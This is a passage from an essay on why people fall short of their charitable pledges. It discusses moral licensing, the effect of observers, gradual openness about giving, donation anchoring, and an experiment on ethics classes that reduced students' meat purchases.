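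Marta has already signed something like an oath, and it didn't work. One difference is that the participants chose whether to cheat almost immediately, while she had a year of paydays in which to forget. It would be better to have her confirm under oath each month what she has paid, because she couldn't do that honestly without looking at her bank statement.

### When a good deed becomes an excuse

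A public pledge may even reduce what people give, if they treat the pledge as their good deed. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 studies of 7,397 people and estimated that this moral licensing effect averages about 0.31 standard deviations, though the earlier doubts about selective publication apply here too. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), who reviewed 217 effects of earlier good deeds, note that people sometimes keep behaving well instead.

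An audience may help determine which happens. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) compares more than a hundred experiments according to whether anyone observed the first good deed. The licensing effect was roughly 0.6 standard deviations when somebody did and less than 0.2 when nobody did. This suggests that a good deed improves people's reputation, which leaves them freer to behave less well afterwards. If people licensed themselves mainly to protect a private self-image, an audience shouldn't matter this much. But relatively few experiments had an observer, and those that did may have differed in other ways.

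This fits the self-deception reading and Andreoni and Serra-Garcia's finding that people take credit for agreeing to give. If Marta signed her pledge at a lunch where everyone applauded, she may have felt by the end of it that she had already done her part. Observers can therefore help or harm depending on what they observe, so her colleagues should ignore the pledge and ask her in December what she paid.

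### Making people easier to read

In a 2024 reply, the gears to ascension proposes a more ambitious version of this remedy. People would gradually reduce the mismatch between their inner and outer behaviour, and expect more openness and care from each other as they did so. The reply argues that much of the current pressure to be caring comes from "an adversarial evaluation game", in which people try to pass each other's tests and catch each other out, and so are rewarded for seeming to care. The aim is to move smoothly to conditions in which people can safely let others see what they are like.

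The proposal is gradual because sudden disclosure would give people a reason to lie. If Marta's office published everyone's donations tomorrow, she would have to either face humiliation or misstate what she gave. If her colleagues began by admitting to each other that they give less than they meant to, she could say the same and lose little. Over time they might learn to judge each other well enough to meet David Gauthier's condition for conditional cooperators to do better than defectors.

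Admitting a shortfall may harm people's reputations less than they fear. In 2017 Jillian Jordan and colleagues found that people dislike hypocrites largely because their condemnation of others falsely suggests that they behave better themselves. Participants did not think badly of someone who condemned a wrong but admitted to sometimes committing it. Marta could therefore keep saying that people should give 5%, as long as she also admits that she gave 0.5%.

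According to the reply, the pressure could enforce bad demands. People might compete over which demands become popular instead of over money, and the demands that win need not help anybody. Suppose the office starts a list of good deeds, and a colleague whose brother runs a theatre gets donations to the arts included. Someone who spends every evening looking after a sick parent has nothing to put on the list and begins to look selfish. The reply adds that people who object to moral pressure have often noticed demands that are bad even by the standards of those who make them.

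Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Hypocrisy Trap* (2025), an excerpt from Michael Hallsworth's book of the same name, raises the related worry that accusations of hypocrisy can get out of control, "turning every imperfection into a scandal". If Marta's colleagues mock anyone who misses a target, the safest course is to set no target. Someone who has never pledged anything and gives nothing would then look better than Marta, who gave $300.

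These warnings are reasons not to rush and not to let the most vocal people write the list, but they don't show that greater openness would fail. No experiment has tested the proposal as a whole, and the studies of observation measured only how people behave when others can see a particular act. It would be much harder for others to see why someone acted, since people often don't know their own motives.

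### Changing the target

If Marta is aiming for the middle of her peer group, the most direct remedy is to raise her idea of where the middle is. Jen Shang and Rachel Croson worked with an American public radio station whose listeners phoned in to donate. Before callers said how much they would give, the person answering told some of them that another member had given $75, $180 or $300. Mentioning the $300 gift raised the average donation by about 12%.

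In a related experiment, Croson and Shang told some members about a donor who had given less than they had given the year before. These members tended to reduce their gifts. As noted earlier, moral mediocrity predicts this kind of drop, and weakness of will doesn't explain it. But the members listen to the station they were paying for, so some may have felt that they had been contributing more than their fair share.

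The other remedy is to persuade people to aim higher. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether ethics classes can do this, with 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses. They assigned some students to read an article on the ethics of eating meat and others to read one on charitable giving. The students could also watch a video on their topic, and then discussed the topic for 50 minutes. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is wrong, compared with 29% of the charity group.

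The researchers then examined 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students. The share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others. A follow-up by the same researchers found that students bought less meat after such a class, whether or not they had watched footage of factory farms.

A drop of seven percentage points is large compared with the change in opinion. The class seems to have convinced about 14% of the students. If those students were the only ones who changed what they ate, and they bought as many meals as anyone else, they would have had to give up almost all meat on campus to account for the drop. More likely, some of them cut down, and so did some students who hadn't agreed with the argument.

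This fits poorly with Schwitzgebel's own theory, which predicts that people who learn a common practice is wrong will change their opinions more than their conduct. He could reply that the students discussed the subject with their classmates, which may also have changed their idea of what their peers do. He and his colleagues say it is unclear which part of the teaching made the difference: the argument, the video, the discussion or the example of a teaching assistant who didn't eat meat.

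The result also only partly supports the failure reading. It shows that people can act on a moral argument without a binding commitment or anyone watching what they buy. But the students who changed may have been those who found it easy, and most of those who agreed that factory farming is wrong may have kept buying some meat. The researchers tracked meals, not donations, so we don't know whether the students who had discussed charity gave more.

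Marta accepted the conclusion of the argument for giving when she signed. If a class on famine made her give more, she may have been less convinced in January than she sounded. Or she may have been convinced but had stopped thinking about why by payday.
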